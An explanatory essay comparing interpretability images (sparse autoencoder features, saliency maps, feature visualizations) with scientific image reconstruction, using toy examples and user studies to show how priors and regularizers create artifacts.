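# Checking interpretability images for artifacts with methods from scientific image reconstruction

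## How a reconstructed image depends on assumptions

Image reconstruction computes a picture from measurements that are not themselves a picture. A CT scanner measures how much X-ray gets through the body along many lines, and an array of radio telescopes measures correlations between the signals from pairs of antennas. The measurements usually do not fully determine the image, so software fills in the rest using assumptions about what the kind of object being imaged tends to look like. Good assumptions can make the image sharper than the instrument alone would allow, but bad ones add structure that the object does not have, and the resulting image can look just as convincing.

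Interpretability, the study of what a trained neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs, faces much the same difficulty. Its researchers also make images, and a raw image of a network's inner workings is mostly unreadable until someone adds assumptions that make it clearer. Astronomers, microscopists and medical physicists have had to learn how to separate the object's contribution to an image from the method's. They plant known structures in test data, run their methods where there is nothing to find, and have teams work without seeing one another's results. Many of these checks have counterparts for neural networks, some for images and others for audits, which examine a model for hidden or unwanted properties.

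### One measurement, two pixels

A forward model is a rule for calculating the data that a known object would produce. For a linear imaging system, Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, write it as g = Hθ + n, where θ is the list of pixel values, H is a matrix describing the instrument, n is noise and g is the data. Calculating g from θ takes only arithmetic, but the inverse problem, recovering θ from g, may have no single answer.

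A two-pixel example shows why a reconstructed image depends on assumptions. Suppose an instrument records only the sum of the two pixels' brightnesses. If the true object is (8, 2), the reading is 10. An analyst who knows the forward model exactly and has no noise still cannot recover the object, because (8, 2), (5, 5), (10, 0) and even (13, −3) all give 10. Adding brightness to one pixel and subtracting the same amount from the other never changes the reading. The set of all such changes, here every multiple of (1, −1), is the null space of the instrument. Bhadra and colleagues call objects in the null space "invisible" to the imaging system.

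A question is identifiable if the available data determine its answer uniquely. The total brightness of the two pixels is identifiable, but which pixel is brighter is not. A more precise reading of the sum would not show which is brighter, but measuring the difference would. If x₁ − x₂ = 6, only (8, 2) remains.

Without that second measurement, the analyst needs a prior, which is an assumption about the object made before seeing the data. If the analyst assumes there is no reason to expect brightness to concentrate anywhere, and so picks the image with the smallest Euclidean norm, √(x₁² + x₂²), the answer is (5, 5). If the analyst instead assumes the sky is mostly dark, and so picks the sparsest image, the one with the fewest lit pixels, the answer can be either (10, 0) or (0, 10), since the data don't favor either pixel. All three images fit the measurement perfectly, but none is correct.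 The smallest-norm image loses the contrast between the pixels, and the sparse images show a single bright source where there were two.

The true object, (8, 2), is the sum of a part the instrument can detect, (5, 5), and a part it cannot, (3, −3). The smallest-norm prior sets the undetectable part to zero, while the sparse prior sets it to (5, −5). The candidate images differ only in this part, so comparing them with the data cannot distinguish between them.

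Some priors are less speculative than these. Brightness cannot be negative, so the analyst can safely discard (13, −3), but this leaves every image between (10, 0) and (0, 10).

An artifact is any structure in an image that comes from the method and not from the object. Bhadra and colleagues note that artifacts have several causes, including a wrong model of the instrument or of the noise. For example, if the detector were a tenth less sensitive to the second pixel, the reading would be 9.8, and an analyst who assumed equal sensitivity would get even the total wrong. Bhadra and colleagues reserve the word hallucination for false structure that the prior adds and that nobody could stably recover from the measurements. The reconstruction (5, 5) contains a small hallucination of this kind, because its second pixel has five units of brightness where the object has two.

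The word "stably" matters because real instruments rarely have a clean boundary between what they can and cannot measure. Suppose the analyst gets a second reading that is almost a copy of the first, x₁ + 1.01·x₂ = 10.02. Together, the two readings give the answer (8, 2). But an error of 0.03 in the second reading, which raises it to 10.05, moves the answer to (5, 5). A prior therefore also has to supply the parts of the object that the data determine so weakly that noise swamps them, and Bhadra and colleagues include these parts in a generalized null space.

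### The objective that astronomers minimize

Analysts usually score candidate images on both how well they fit the data and how well they match the analysts' assumptions, then search for the best combined score, rather than considering only images that fit the data perfectly. The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT), a worldwide array of radio telescopes whose team published the first image of a black hole's shadow, is a good example because its data are unusually sparse.

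At any moment, each pair of telescopes in a radio interferometer measures one component of the image's Fourier transform, which represents the image as a sum of brightness waves of different widths and directions. As the Earth rotates, the pairs trace curves through the transform. A handful of telescopes produces only a few curves, and the rest of the transform goes unmeasured.

For the galaxy M87 the EHT had seven stations at five sites, so at most 21 pairs at any moment. The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration (2019), in *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV*, describes one family of its methods as a search for the image I that minimizes

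J(I) = Σ α_D χ²_D(I) − Σ β_R S_R(I)

The first sum runs over the kinds of data. Each χ² term takes the data that the image I would have produced, subtracts the real data, divides by the expected noise, squares the result and averages. A value near 1 means the image fits the data about as well as the noise allows. The second sum runs over regularizers, which are terms that favor images fitting the prior. It is subtracted because the team defines each S as a negative penalty, so an image that fits the prior better has a higher S. The weights α and β set how much each term counts.

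In the two-pixel case, increasing the regularizer's weight λ worsens the fit to the data. Minimizing (x₁ + x₂ − 10)² + λ(x₁² + x₂²) gives 10/(2 + λ) for each pixel. When λ is close to zero, the image is close to (5, 5), as before. With λ = 0.1, each pixel drops to about 4.76 and the sum to 9.52. With λ = 2, the image is (2.5, 2.5), whose sum is half the reading. The EHT team similarly warns that too much weight on the regularizers in its own objective produces images that no longer fit the data acceptably.

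Such an objective also has a probabilistic interpretation. Bhadra and colleagues explain that if the penalty is the negative logarithm of the object's prior probability, the image with the best total is the most probable one given the data. The regularizer is then an assumption about which objects are common. The EHT team notes, however, that its images do not typically have a formal probabilistic meaning, even though the methods often come from probabilistic arguments.

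Regularizers encode different expectations about the image. The ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute pixel values, favors sparse images, and relative entropy favors images similar to a preset blob. Total variation adds up the sizes of the brightness changes between neighboring pixels, and total squared variation adds up their squares. If brightness rises by 10 along a row of pixels, the total variation is 10 whether the rise is a single jump or five steps of 2, but the total squared variation is 100 for the jump and only 20 for the steps. Total variation therefore allows sharp edges, while total squared variation turns them into ramps. A soft edge in an image made with total squared variation is thus weak evidence that the real edge is soft.

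Some priors are less visible than a regularizer, such as the choice to set unmeasured frequencies to zero. Honma, Akiyama and colleagues (2014) give a one-dimensional example in *Super-resolution imaging with radio interferometer using sparse modeling*. A single point of light has a Fourier transform equal to 1 at every frequency, but an interferometer measures it only for frequencies between −1 and 1. The standard procedure sets the rest to zero, which is a poor assumption here, and the resulting image is a peak of finite width with an endless series of ripples beside it. Setting the transform to 1 out to a frequency of 2 or 4 fits the measurements equally well and gives a sharper peak. If the analyst instead requires that brightness never be negative, the true point is the only image that fits the measurements. Honma and colleagues add that selecting a solution by an extra constraint is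 not guaranteed to work in every case.

Sparsity deserves a closer look, because interpretability researchers rely on it heavily. Counting the nonzero pixels directly is the obvious measure, but searching for the image with the smallest count means trying every combination, which is hopeless for large images. Honma and colleagues therefore replace the count with the ℓ1 norm and minimize

‖z − Ax‖² + Λ‖x‖₁

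where z is the data, A the forward model and x the image. Statisticians know this formula as LASSO. A body of theory called compressed sensing gives conditions under which the replacement finds exactly the sparsest solution. The two-pixel example does not meet them: every non-negative pair that adds up to 10 has the same ℓ1 norm, so the norm cannot choose between (5, 5) and (10, 0), and only the count can. When the true object really is sparse and the measurements are varied enough, the method can recover detail finer than the nominal resolution of the array. When the object is not sparse, it still returns a sparse image.

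### Features from a sparse autoencoder

The interpretability results that matter most here are attribution maps, feature visualizations and the features learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE is the most similar to sparse image reconstruction, even though its output is not always an image.

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer holds a list of numbers called activations. One number in the list belongs to one neuron. It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one thing, but often it does not. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a small language model in which a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more properties than they have neurons by giving each property its own direction, that is, its own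 mixture of neurons. An SAE is a second, simpler model that tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list f of mostly zero values, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation x̂ by adding up learned directions, each multiplied by its value in f. Training minimizes, averaged over many activation vectors,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

An SAE feature is one of these learned directions, together with the values it takes on different inputs. Researchers usually interpret a feature by collecting the inputs that give it a high value.

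The SAE's loss has the same two terms as the formula of Honma and colleagues, with the activation vector in place of the telescope data and f in place of the image. The resemblance has a common source in compressed sensing. *Superresolution Interferometric Imaging with Sparse Modeling Using Total Squared Variation* (2018) traces the EHT's sparse methods to it and to LASSO, and Bricken and colleagues appeal to it as well. They describe the task as inverting a "very rectangular matrix". Their activation vectors had 512 entries and their largest SAE had 131,072 features, so there were 256 unknowns for every equation. This is solvable only by assuming sparsity. One difference is that astronomers know the matrix A from the physics of the telescopes, whereas the SAE has to learn its matrix of directions from the same data that it decomposes.

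Another two-dimensional example shows the effect of the penalty. Suppose an activation vector is (3, 3) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). The SAE can rebuild the vector as 3 of the first plus 3 of the second, with an ℓ1 penalty of 6, or as 4.24 of the diagonal alone, with a penalty of 4.24. Both reconstructions are exact, but the diagonal has the lower penalty, so training may merge two separate properties into one feature if they often occur together.

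Bricken and colleagues may have found a real case of this. They had expected one feature for the word "the" and another for the subject of the text, but their SAE had hundreds of features for "the", such as one for "the" in physics texts and another for "the" in mathematics. They thought the ℓ1 penalty might be pushing too far towards sparsity. They also thought the network itself probably represents such combinations as units to some extent, because this would let it predict the next word more sharply. The loss alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

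Later SAEs have changed the details of the training method more than its structure. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still trains on reconstruction error plus a sparsity term. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) multiplies each value in the penalty by the length of its direction. Without this change, the SAE could halve a value and double the length of its direction, which would halve that value's penalty without changing the reconstruction. The TopK variant drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the largest values for each input. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that this makes SAEs easier to compare, since the ℓ1 penalty controls sparsity only indirectly.

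But switching to a different SAE variant also changes the prior, as Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions*. An SAE with the standard encoder works well only if a flat boundary can separate each concept from the others. TopK relaxes that requirement but assumes that every concept takes up the same number of dimensions. Networks appear to violate both assumptions. For instance, some models arrange the days of the week on a circle, which needs two dimensions, while a simpler concept needs one. In experiments ranging from synthetic data to real activations, Hindupur and colleagues found that SAEs missed the concepts that broke their assumptions, and that switching types could reveal some concepts and hide others. All the variants they tested also assume that concepts are directions, an assumption that *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026)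 makes explicit.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map, or saliency map, is a heat map over one input, meant to show which parts drove the network's output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes its maps from the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each pixel would change the score for a class such as "dog". The paper motivates this with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the gradient gives that function's weights.

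The gradient is computed exactly in a single backward pass through the network, with no missing data and no regularizer. The assumption is that a pixel the score is sensitive to also drove the score. For example, if a unit (a neuron or channel of a network) computes a(x) = x₁ + 0.9·x₂, its gradient for the input (0, 10) is (1, 0.9). The map therefore marks the first pixel as more important, although that pixel is dark and contributed nothing. Multiplying each weight by the pixel's value is an equally correct calculation, but it gives (0, 9) and marks only the second pixel. Smaller choices also affect the picture. For color images, Simonyan and colleagues kept only the largest gradient among the color channels, and they averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored copies of each image.

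### Feature visualization

A feature visualization is an image that a researcher optimizes to activate a chosen unit or direction strongly. It belongs to no particular input; the aim is to show what the unit responds to in general. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, started from random pixels, computed how the unit's activation would change with each pixel, moved the image a small step in the direction of increase, rescaled it to a fixed norm, and repeated this until the activation stopped rising. Simonyan and colleagues replaced the fixed norm with a penalty. In general form, the researcher looks for the image x that maximizes

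a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation and R is a regularizer, such as the squared Euclidean norm in Simonyan and colleagues' version.

For the unit a(x) = x₁ + 0.9·x₂, the image that maximizes the activation depends heavily on R. Without a limit on the image, there is no maximum, since brighter pixels always raise the activation. If the researcher limits the Euclidean norm of the image to 1, the best image is proportional to the unit's weights, with two pixels of nearly equal brightness, about (0.74, 0.67), and an activation of about 1.35. If the researcher instead limits the sum of absolute values to 1, the best image is (1, 0), because moving brightness from the first pixel to the second reduces its effect by a tenth. Someone who saw only this second image would conclude that the unit ignores x₂, even if the weight on x₂ were 0.999.

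A regularizer is just as necessary in real networks. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, report that optimizing without one produces noise and meaningless fine patterns that still activate the network strongly. Penalizing fine patterns reduces them but also suppresses genuine edges. Randomly shifting and rotating the image during optimization removes noise but favors structure that still activates the network after being moved. A prior learned from real photographs gives the most lifelike pictures, but Olah and colleagues acknowledge that it may then be unclear which parts came from the network.

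Some interpretability methods use the same regularizers as astronomers. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) used total variation with an adjustable exponent. Their images had isolated spikes when the exponent was 1. Raising it to 2 removed the spikes but made the images blurrier. With that exponent, the formula is the same as the Event Horizon Telescope's total squared variation, apart from scaling. The network was the same throughout, so the spikes and the blur came from the regularizer, not the network.

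Even the search procedure can act as a prior. Olah and colleagues got quite different visualizations when they optimized Fourier components instead of pixels, with the same objective. They could not determine whether this only sped up the search or also regularized it. Similarly, the EHT team says that data preparation, the optimization method and the field of view can influence its images as much as the regularizer does.

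The analogy is limited because maximizing an activation is not, strictly speaking, an inverse problem. In the first two-pixel example, there was a true object, (8, 2), and more measurements would have led to it. Here, the researcher knows the function a(x) completely and is looking for its highest point under a constraint. The results (0.74, 0.67) and (1, 0) are correct answers to slightly different questions, and neither is the true picture of the unit. Mahendran and Vedaldi's work includes both kinds of problem. When they reconstruct an image from the activations it caused, they are solving an inverse problem, since there is a real original and some information about it has been lost. When they maximize an activation, they keep the regularizers and change only the term that compares the image with its target.

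The regularizer has the same effect in image reconstruction as in feature visualization. An instrument that records x₁ + 0.9·x₂, as the unit does, reads 9.8 when pointed at the object (8, 2). The image with the smallest Euclidean norm that fits this reading is about (5.41, 4.87), and the one with the smallest sum of absolute values is (9.8, 0). These images match the two feature visualizations except in overall brightness.

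## How feature visualizations mislead

The standard recipe for feature visualization comes from *Feature Visualization*, by Olah and colleagues. They worked on GoogLeNet (also called Inception-V1), a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They usually visualized a channel, a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at every position in the image. The recipe combines several regularizers, each of which removes a different kind of content from the picture.

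### The standard recipe

The search starts from random noise, like the method of Erhan and colleagues, and changes the image in small steps that raise the channel's activation. Olah and colleagues took 2,560 steps for their published images. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that such a search finds only a local maximum, so starting from different noise can produce a different picture.

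Without regularizers, noise and fine patterns dominate the picture, even if the search runs long enough to show some of what the channel detects. Olah and colleagues don't fully understand why, but they think an important cause is that some layers skip pixels. If a filter adds up three neighboring pixels, then moves along by two and repeats, every other pixel falls under two positions of the filter and the rest fall under only one. The gradient along a row is then 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on, and every step of the search adds stripes that have nothing to do with what the network has learned. The patterns also seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them.

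A frequency penalty reduces this noise directly, either by penalizing differences between neighboring pixels or by blurring the image at every step. Averaging each pixel with its two neighbors turns the stripes 1, 2, 1, 2 into 1.67, 1.33, 1.67, 1.33, which has a third of the contrast. But it also turns a sharp edge, where brightness jumps from 0 to 10, into the ramp 0, 3.3, 6.7, 10. The visualization of a channel that detects sharp edges therefore shows soft ones. Filters that blur less across strong edges only partly solve this.

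Random transformations change the image before each step. The software pads it, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, resizes it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops it. In the example with stripes, a shift of one pixel moves the double weight onto the pixels that had the single weight. Over many random shifts, every pixel gets an average push of 1.5, so the stripes don't build up. But if a channel depends on a pattern at one exact position or angle, the visualization will not show it.

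Finally, Olah and colleagues optimize Fourier components instead of pixels, scaling them so that all frequencies have equal energy. Photographs have much more energy in broad waves than in fine ones, so a step of a given size now changes broad shapes much more than fine texture. The red, green and blue values in photographs also tend to rise and fall together, so Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training images and used them to choose color coordinates that vary independently. These changes don't move the objective's maxima, but they can change which one the search reaches. Even with every other regularizer turned off, they seemed to reduce fine patterns. The statistics of photographs can thus influence the picture through a step that is not part of the objective.

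Researchers still use variants of this recipe. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies it to directions that represent concepts such as "boat" or "horse", and *SALVE* (2025) applies total variation and random transformations to the features of a sparse autoencoder. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed regularizers may introduce biases from outside the network.

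A single picture can also show only part of what a channel detects. For one channel, the basic search produced two eyes and some downward curves, which suggests the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then optimized several images together, with a "diversity term" that penalized similarity between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so they concluded that the channel mostly detects fur texture. Photographs that activated the channel were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon with a similar color and texture to dog fur. But Olah and colleagues note that the diversity term can add unrelated structure, such as eyes. An eye in a visualization might therefore come from the channel, from a search that found only one of several possible images, or from the diversity term.

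The researcher then has to choose which picture to show. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) optimized images for a model that predicts brain responses. For a brain area known to respond to faces, every run produced something face-like, but the run with the highest activation was not the clearest face. The paper recommends choosing representative images by inspection. This is fairly safe for an area that neuroscientists have studied for decades, but for a unit nobody understands yet, it lets the viewer's expectations determine which picture counts as typical.

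### How the network processes a visualization

An image can strongly activate a unit through a different path in the network than photographs do. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested for this in Inception-V1. They chose units in the last layer because each one represents a single class, so it is clear what the unit should detect. If a visualization of the "cat" unit shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

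To compare two images at a given layer, they used the Spearman correlation. This ranks the layer's units by activation for each image and measures how well the two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to about 0 for unrelated orders. They then put the result on a scale set by photographs:

score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_vis is the similarity between visualizations and photographs of the same class, s_same is the similarity between two photographs of one class, and s_diff is the similarity between photographs of different classes. For example, if s_same is 0.50, s_diff is 0.30 and s_vis is 0.32, the score is 0.1. For a visualization of the cat class, a score of 1 means it resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble one another, and 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does.

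Comparing every pair of photographs from different classes at every layer would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the team sampled the pairs. They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualizations for each, and used only photographs that the network classified correctly. The visualizations scored near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

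Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in simple properties such as edges and colors, which the early layers detect. But the scores were also low in layers that Olah and colleagues had described as detecting more complex things, and those layers should detect a cat in a good picture of one. Some rise in the scores near the last layer was almost inevitable, because the search directly maximizes a unit in that layer. Geirhos and colleagues conclude from these results that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images.

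That conclusion is broader than the experiment, which covered one network, one visualization method and the units of one layer. The measure also counts every unit in a layer equally, so a cat visualization without the sofas and lawns common in cat photographs would lose some similarity even if its fur were exactly right. This seems unlikely to lower its score to that of a pizza image in so many layers.

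Another possible explanation is that any unusual image would fail the check. After a reviewer raised this possibility, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the baselines using two other sets of photographs, one containing only objects from outside the network's 1,000 classes. In these sets, too, photographs of the same class resembled each other more than the visualizations resembled ordinary photographs, except in the last few layers. They concluded that a difference in image type alone could not explain the result. But this control has a weakness, because two photographs from the same unusual set are unusual in the same way, which helps them match. A closer test would compare drawings of cats with photographs of cats, since a drawing differs from a photograph much as a visualization does.

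Passing the check would not prove a visualization right either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass, in a network whose training photographs always showed cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, and a viewer would probably conclude that the unit detects cows.

### Predicting a unit from its peak

Better regularizers might bring visualizations closer to photographs, but a feature visualization would still only approximate the input at which a function is highest. Knowing that input reveals little about the function's values elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues formalize this as a theorem. They suppose that a user knows exactly which inputs produce a unit's highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, which is more than a real visualization provides. The user may apply any rule to predict the activation for other inputs.

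The simplest rule is to always guess halfway between the lowest and highest values, which is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem shows that no rule can guarantee anything better for neural networks in general. Whatever the rule, for any function there is another with the same highest and lowest points on which the rule is wrong by at least half the range somewhere. This is true even if the user knows that the function is piecewise affine (made of straight pieces) or that it never changes direction.

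Three functions of a single input x show why. Each is lowest at x = 0 and highest at x = 1.

| | x = 0 | x = 0.25 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.75 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late rise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Straight line | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Early rise | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that x = 1 is the visualization and x = 0.5 is an ordinary photograph that partly resembles it. The late-rising unit does not respond to the photograph, while the early-rising unit responds at its maximum. A user who predicts a response of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 in both cases, and any other prediction is worse for one of them. Each function has a flat stretch, so it reaches its lowest or highest value at more than one point. Tilting the flat stretches very slightly would remove these ties and barely change the user's error.

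If the user knows that the function is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points, they can rule out the early rise but not the other two functions. Those two differ by 0.5 at the midpoint, so any prediction there is wrong by at least 0.25 for one of them. Geirhos and colleagues prove the same bound, a quarter of the range, for convex functions in general. The two end points determine the whole function only if the user knows that its graph is a single straight line.

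With two inputs, even knowing which images give a unit's highest and lowest values is not always enough to determine its behavior. Suppose both pixels range from 0 to 1, and one unit computes x₁ while another computes 1 − x₂. Both can reach their highest value at (1, 0) and their lowest at (0, 1), but for the image (1, 1) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. A regularizer that limits the image's Euclidean norm can help. As the earlier two-pixel example showed, it makes the best image for a linear unit proportional to the unit's weights, which determine its behavior everywhere, but the user still has to know beforehand that the unit is linear.

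The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that training often produces networks with such misleading units. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open. They found preliminary evidence that simpler units are easier to understand. For 84 units of Inception-V1, they measured how sharply the search changed direction in its first steps. People's scores in an earlier experiment tended to be lower for units where the search turned more (a correlation of −0.36). A measure based on the whole path of the search showed no such relationship.

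Photographs that activate a unit most strongly have the same limitation, since two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and differ elsewhere. Adding more examples from the top of the range, synthetic or real, therefore doesn't solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore what a unit might do but not to confirm it, and always combining them with other methods.

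### Experiments with people

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) had already measured how well people could predict a unit's behavior from such images. They showed participants nine images that strongly activated a channel of Inception-V1 and nine that activated it very little, then asked them which of two new photographs also activated the channel strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. The ten participants were right in 82% of trials when the example images were synthetic and 92% when they were photographs. They were also more confident with photographs and, when they answered correctly, about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs.

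The team had included photographs only as a simple baseline, so their advantage was a surprise. People who knew about neural networks did no better than those who didn't, and photographs kept their advantage even for channels chosen for their clear visualizations. The test images were also photographs, which could have made the comparison unfair. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how networks behave on natural images, which seems right for this use. The team also deliberately made the task easy by taking the two test photographs from opposite ends of the channel's range.

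Defenders of synthetic images could still argue that predicting activations was the wrong test, because Olah and colleagues had recommended optimization for separating what causes a unit to respond from what merely occurs alongside the cause. For example, dog eyes and dog faces usually appear together in photographs, so photographs alone may not show which of them matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this advantage directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered part of each with a plain square, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

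Fifty people took part under each condition. Those who saw no example images were right 60% of the time. Those who saw synthetic images were right 67% of the time, and the groups who saw photographs or other kinds of examples scored between 66% and 67%. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored 63%. Synthetic images helped, but showed no sign of revealing causes better than photographs did.

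These results came from a single network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the first task to nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for every network. They then repeated the task on two of the networks with slightly less extreme test photographs, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell close to chance with synthetic examples and dropped sharply with photographs. Most of what people had learned was useless for these slightly weaker activations, much as one would expect if many units resembled the late-rising function in the table.

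More recent work suggests that even the original accuracies were inflated. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with two networks but replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about what it detects. Participants should have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for the other, apparently because they could rule out an answer by looking at the images that activated the unit least. This strategy probably raised accuracy in the earlier studies too. It does not explain the advantage of photographs, however, because Borowski and colleagues found the same advantage without the least activating images.

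To remove this shortcut, Colin and colleagues designed two new tasks, using sparse autoencoder features from six more modern networks. Participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and heat maps showing where the feature was active. They then either clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond or described the feature in words. Average clicking scores ranged from 71 to 86 across the networks, where 50 is chance. People can therefore learn something about a feature from these materials, although the experiment does not show how much the synthetic image contributed. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their performance, as they were most confident about the features of a network called DINOv2, which had the lowest score for clicking and the second lowest for how well the descriptions matched the images.

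Newer visualization methods may do better than the 2017 recipe. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a covering-square test with 174 participants, in which the choice of method affected how often people were right. The methods tested included a newer one called MACO. *VITAL* (2025) includes a similar user study of another method. The test in *Sparks of Explainability* used units from the output layer, which stand for named classes, so a participant who recognizes the class in the picture already has most of the answer. Units in the middle of a network, where researchers most need help, are a harder test.

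### Combining visualizations with other evidence

Olah and colleagues never proposed relying on visualizations alone. They wrote that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and they checked what the pictures suggested against photographs from the dataset, as with the fur channel. *Zoom In* (2020) went further and proposed studying circuits, meaning the connections between neurons and the algorithms those connections carry out. On this view, the experiments with people tested a use of visualizations that few experts had recommended.

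The study with covered squares tested part of this reply. One group saw five photographs and four synthetic images together, and it did no better than the groups who saw only one kind. But these participants spent only seconds on each question, could not try out their own ideas on the network, and had no information about circuits. The result is evidence against the idea that the two kinds of image help people more when shown together, but not against the slower work that specialists do.

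Photographs also have weaknesses, so there is good reason to supplement them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that features in early layers often respond to only a few small patches of a photograph, sometimes just one, so the whole photograph gives little idea of what the feature detects. Showing only those patches worked better, so solving this problem did not require synthetic images.

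The best evidence for the defenders comes from a family of neurons in Inception-V1 that detect curves. *Curve Detectors* uses feature visualization to argue that curves cause the neurons to respond, since optimizing an image for one of them produces a curve. To argue that the neurons respond to curves in general, it relies mainly on drawn curves of many radii, with different colors, brightnesses and textures. It also sorts photographs by how strongly they activate the neurons, and finds that the weaker responses come from related shapes such as edges and angles. *Curve Circuits* (2021) uses the network's weights to work out how it detects curves, and applies the same ideas to build artificial curve neurons by hand. These respond roughly as the originals do across a range of radii and orientations.

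This answers the objection based on the theorem for these neurons, because the researchers measured the responses at many points below the peak instead of inferring them from the picture. The hand-built neurons are stronger evidence, because neurons built from a wrong account of the weights would probably have behaved differently. The researchers used the visualizations to choose what to test, which is the exploratory use that Geirhos and colleagues recommend, and relied mostly on other methods for confirmation.

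It is unclear how far this approach extends. For a neuron that responds to curves, a researcher can draw curves at any radius and orientation and measure the response to each. But Olah and colleagues also found a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies, and nobody knows in advance which properties to vary for such a neuron.

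## Checking an image against the data behind it

The researchers who studied curve neurons tested their account by comparing it with measured responses. Imaging scientists routinely make a simpler comparison. They use the forward model to calculate the data an image would have produced, then compare the result with the real measurements. If an instrument adds up two pixels and reads 10, an image with pixel values of 4 and 4 would give 8, so it must be wrong, however plausible it looks.

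### Residuals and closure phases

Each pair of telescopes in a radio interferometer measures a complex number called the visibility. Its size, the amplitude, gives the strength of one of the image's brightness waves, and its angle, the phase, gives the wave's position. For N measured visibilities V and the values V̂ that a candidate image predicts, the χ² in the objective of the Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration is the mean squared standardized residual:

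χ² = (1/2N) Σ |V − V̂|² / σ²

Here σ is the expected noise in each of a visibility's real and imaginary parts. Noise alone makes |V − V̂|² about 2σ² on average, so a correct image should have a χ² of about 1. For example, if an image's predictions for three visibilities with σ = 0.1 are off by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, χ² is exactly 1. If all three are off by 0.3, χ² is 4.5, and the image doesn't fit the data. A χ² far below 1 is also a bad sign, because it suggests that the image reproduces the noise or that the estimate of σ is too high.

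The EHT team warns against reading too much into the exact value. The formula does not correct for the number of independent quantities in the image that could be adjusted to fit the data. Self-calibration can also affect the value, because it estimates each station's errors by making the data agree as well as possible with a trial image. A good fit afterwards is therefore partly circular. The displayed image may also differ from the one that was tested. CLEAN, the standard imaging method in radio astronomy, builds an image out of points and compares it with the data, then usually blurs it for display. The blurred image does not fit the measured amplitudes.

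Some comparisons avoid the stations' errors altogether. Each station adds an unknown error to the phase of the signal it records, for instance because of the air above it. If e₁ is the error at station 1, and so on, and φ is the true phase for each pair, the measured phases around a triangle of stations are

ψ₁₂ = φ₁₂ + e₁ − e₂

ψ₂₃ = φ₂₃ + e₂ − e₃

ψ₃₁ = φ₃₁ + e₃ − e₁

Each station's error is added to one measured phase and subtracted from another, so the sum of the three measured phases, called the closure phase, equals the sum of the true ones. Suppose the true phases are 40°, 25° and −50°, which add up to 15°, and the station errors are 100°, −30° and 70°. The measured phases are then 170°, −75° and −80°. Each is off by at least 30°, but they still add up to 15°. An image that predicts a closure phase of 60° for this triangle is therefore wrong, and station errors cannot explain the difference.

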